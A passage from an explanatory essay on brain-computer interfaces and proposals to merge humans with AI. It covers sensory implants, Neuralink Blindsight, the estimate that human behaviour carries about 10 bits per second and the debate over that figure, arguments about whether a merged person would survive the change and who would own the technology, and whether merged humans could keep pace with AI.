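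Artificial touch has also worked on a small scale. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which researchers stimulated a paralysed man's cortex so that he felt what a robotic arm was touching. This feedback cut the time he needed to pick up and move objects by about half.

Restoring vision has been harder. Zheng and Meister write that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient was still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. A newer device did better in a trial published in 2025. Of the 32 people who completed a year in the trial, 26 could read noticeably smaller letters on an eye chart than before.

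Neuralink's Blindsight would bypass the eye by sending signals from a camera to an implant in the visual cortex, producing spots of light called phosphenes. In June 2025 Musk expected the first human implants within 6 to 12 months. He missed that deadline, according to AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight*. On 3 December 2026 he said the first implant was imminent. *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026) reports that the company had still released no human data.

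All of these devices produce sensations. Nobody has written a fact or an idea into a human brain, and it is hard to see how anyone would know what to write when nobody can yet read a particular memory from a map of synapses. Jiang argues that skills would be difficult to upload even with perfect stimulation. A pianist's brain has learned to control one pair of hands, with their own muscles, reach and sense of touch, so the same pattern of activity in someone else's brain would be tuned to the wrong hands. Stimulation might make practice more effective, but the learner would still have to practise.

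### Ten bits per second

In arguing for merger, Musk assumes that people think much faster than they can communicate. Zheng and Meister call this assumption the "Musk illusion". They estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second, whether or not the hands are involved.

They start with a fast typist, who types 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, because a reader can often guess the next letter. At five characters a word, the typist's rate is

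$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

The same sum puts speech implants on the same scale, ignoring their errors.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant, 2026 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Stanford speech implant, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Neuralink speech implant, 2026 | 75 | 6.3 |
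| Fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | 13 |

To find out whether muscles are the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in information before acting on it, so that slow fingers don't limit the rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second.

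Zheng and Meister's own table includes some figures well above 10 bits per second, such as 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for ordinary speech in 17 languages. But even 50 is tiny next to the roughly one billion bits per second that the eyes take in. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through his implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest he use a telephone instead.

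The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. He told Zimmer (2024) that including them would make the rate vastly higher, though he accepted the low figure for conscious tasks. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle calculates that describing the body's posture takes about 465 bits per second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10), assuming 14 groups of joints that can each take 10 positions and are recorded 10 times a second.

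Matt Angle runs Paradromics, which promotes faster interfaces, but his other points are good. A low-rate message can still require a high-rate recording, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second for the company's device, and the extra capacity could make decoding more reliable even if no user ever needed to communicate that fast. Angle also points out that experience matters as well as decisions. A basketball player who shoots left for a cat and right for a dog makes a one-bit choice each time, but would play for the experience rather than to make that choice.

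Jiang raises a different problem for very fast output. An implant that records more neurons will also pick up words a person has considered and rejected, or is reading silently. These signals become communication only when the person picks one and confirms that she means it, which she must do at her own pace. Jiang allows that people may have a faster inner stream of plans and meanings than their behaviour reveals, but nobody has measured one.

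The estimate is close to decisive against Musk's original argument. A healthy person who can already talk and type would gain little from an implant that did the same job. If ordinary speech carries 39 bits per second, matching it would make typing at most about four times faster, which is far short of orders of magnitude.

The estimate is a weaker argument against strong merger, in which the machine would be part of the person's thinking instead of something the person talks to. The best available example of two thinking parts joined into one system is the two halves of the brain, which are connected by about 200 million nerve fibres. If each fibre carries one pulse a second, at the 2 bits per pulse that Zheng and Meister use for single neurons, the link could carry up to 400 million bits per second. Nobody knows how much of this capacity the halves need to think as one.

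That many channels would be about 195,000 times the number of electrodes in Neuralink's implant. Getting there by 2045 would take between 17 and 18 doublings, or one about every 13 months, which is far faster than the number of neurons researchers can record at once has grown in the past. The channels would have to write as well as read, without damaging the tissue. Merge Labs hopes to avoid many of the electrodes by using ultrasound, but BCI.INTEL's *Merge Ultrasound BCI* lists the company's device as pre-clinical, with no published human data. No one has built even a prototype of Kurzweil's robots that could do the job in an animal.

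### Whether the person would survive it

Even if engineers solved all these problems, Susan Schneider thinks merging with machines could still kill the people who chose it. In a passage that Fortune reprints, she warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", and that people might unknowingly end their lives this way.

Her argument is partly against patternists, who think a person is a computational pattern. Enhancement would change the pattern by adding new abilities and perhaps removing old habits or memories. A patternist must therefore say how much change is too much, and any limit seems arbitrary.

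The usual reply is that people change gradually all their lives. A woman of forty shares few of her thoughts with the child she was at four, yet nobody says that the child died. Kurzweil similarly describes expansion as what humans have always done. This reply works well for modest enhancements. Chalmers's argument for gradual uploading also gives it some support, but his silicon circuits do exactly what the old neurons did, while circuits that greatly enhanced a person would have to do something else. Schneider has shown that going slowly doesn't guarantee a safe merger, but she hasn't shown that merger would be fatal.

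### Who would merge

In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley's plans for the future, asks who would own the computers and who would be allowed to join, and answers that billionaires would keep the technology for themselves. Torres also argues that people who became software would be a new species of "digital posthumans" and would share memories so freely that they would dissolve into a hive mind. Altman wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools for people and not "entities to replace them". Torres finds this hard to reconcile with Altman's 2017 essay, which guessed that humans would either fade away after creating digital intelligence or work out how to merge with it.

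Ownership is a serious question even for today's implants. When makers of retinal implants failed, patients were left with unsupported hardware in their eyes. Someone whose memory or judgement depended on a company's servers would have much more to lose. The prediction that the rich would shut everyone else out is weaker. Kurzweil has long argued that new technology starts out expensive and becomes cheap, as mobile phones did, and a company usually earns more from millions of customers than from a few. But phones don't require brain surgery, so the comparison supports his argument only if something like his robots replaces the surgeon. Sharing memories at will, as in a hive mind, would require a common format that brains lack. The hive-mind argument also applies more to uploads than to people with implants.

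Advocates of merging reply that staying separate is also dangerous. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will struggle to keep control of the world without a faster "fusion of man and machine". Altman hopes that humans and machines will form a single team because he has the same worry. Both arguments assume that a merged human could keep up with the machines.

### Keeping pace with AI

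A brain connected to a computer still has neurons that take about a millisecond to fire, and the person still makes choices at perhaps 10 bits per second. A language model that writes 50 word fragments a second, at about four characters each, produces about 200 bits per second if each character counts as one bit, as in the estimate for typists. Its developers can also run thousands of copies at once.

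The combined system also has to wait for its biological part, much as Thorstad expects AI projects to wait for experiments. If a task takes a person 100 minutes and the machine can instantly do all but one minute of the work, the pair will be at most 100 times as fast as the person alone. An AI with no biological part can keep speeding up. The pair could catch up by giving the person less to do, but then the machine would be doing nearly everything. If Kurzweil's millionfold increase came almost entirely from the cloud, disconnecting the brain would hardly change what the system could achieve.

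Chess players have already gone through something like a merger with machines. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with their own computers, and for some years a person and a program together played better than either alone. But the programs kept improving, and today a player who overrules one usually chooses a worse move.

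Merged people might still be better than machines at work that depends on human experience, such as judging whether a joke will hurt someone. Advocates can also say that the purpose of merging is to let people set AI's goals, not to make them faster than AI. That is more plausible, and 10 bits per second may be enough for it, since most goals fit into a few sentences. But people can already type a few sentences. Whether an AI pursues the goal they meant depends on how its developers trained it, and a faster connection to the brain wouldn't change that.
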